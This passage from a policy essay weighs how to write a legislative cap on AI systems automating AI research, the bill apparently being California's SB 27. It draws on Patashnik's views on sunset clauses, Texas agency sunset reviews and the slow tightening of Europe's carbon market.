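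Legislators often prefer an expiry date because it makes a controversial law easier to vote for. Patashnik advises against this for laws whose beneficiaries are scattered, which he would try to make last at least ten years. He would put short time limits on programmes that will quickly gain strong defenders, such as dental care for older people. By that reasoning, a cap on AI is a poor candidate for early expiry, because its supporters would have to win the argument again just as attention was fading.

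Texas has reviewed its agencies on a schedule since 1977. According to the National Taxpayers Union's *Reform Legislation Would Help Sunset Outdated Federal Programs*, which favours such reviews, the state has abolished 42 of roughly 600 agencies and merged 54. Most agencies evidently survive the reviews, though few have opponents as rich as AI companies. A cap would be safer if the law required a review every year or two but stayed in force unless legislators voted to end it.

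The European method of starting with a weak rule and tightening it later may be too slow for AI. Europe's carbon market began in 2005, and its price stayed too low to change much for most of the next 13 years. If AI systems take over most AI research within a few years, a cap that started loose and tightened that slowly would become strict only after the period it was meant to slow down. A first version of SB 27 could reasonably compromise on fines or paperwork, but its research percentage would need to be low enough to matter from the start.
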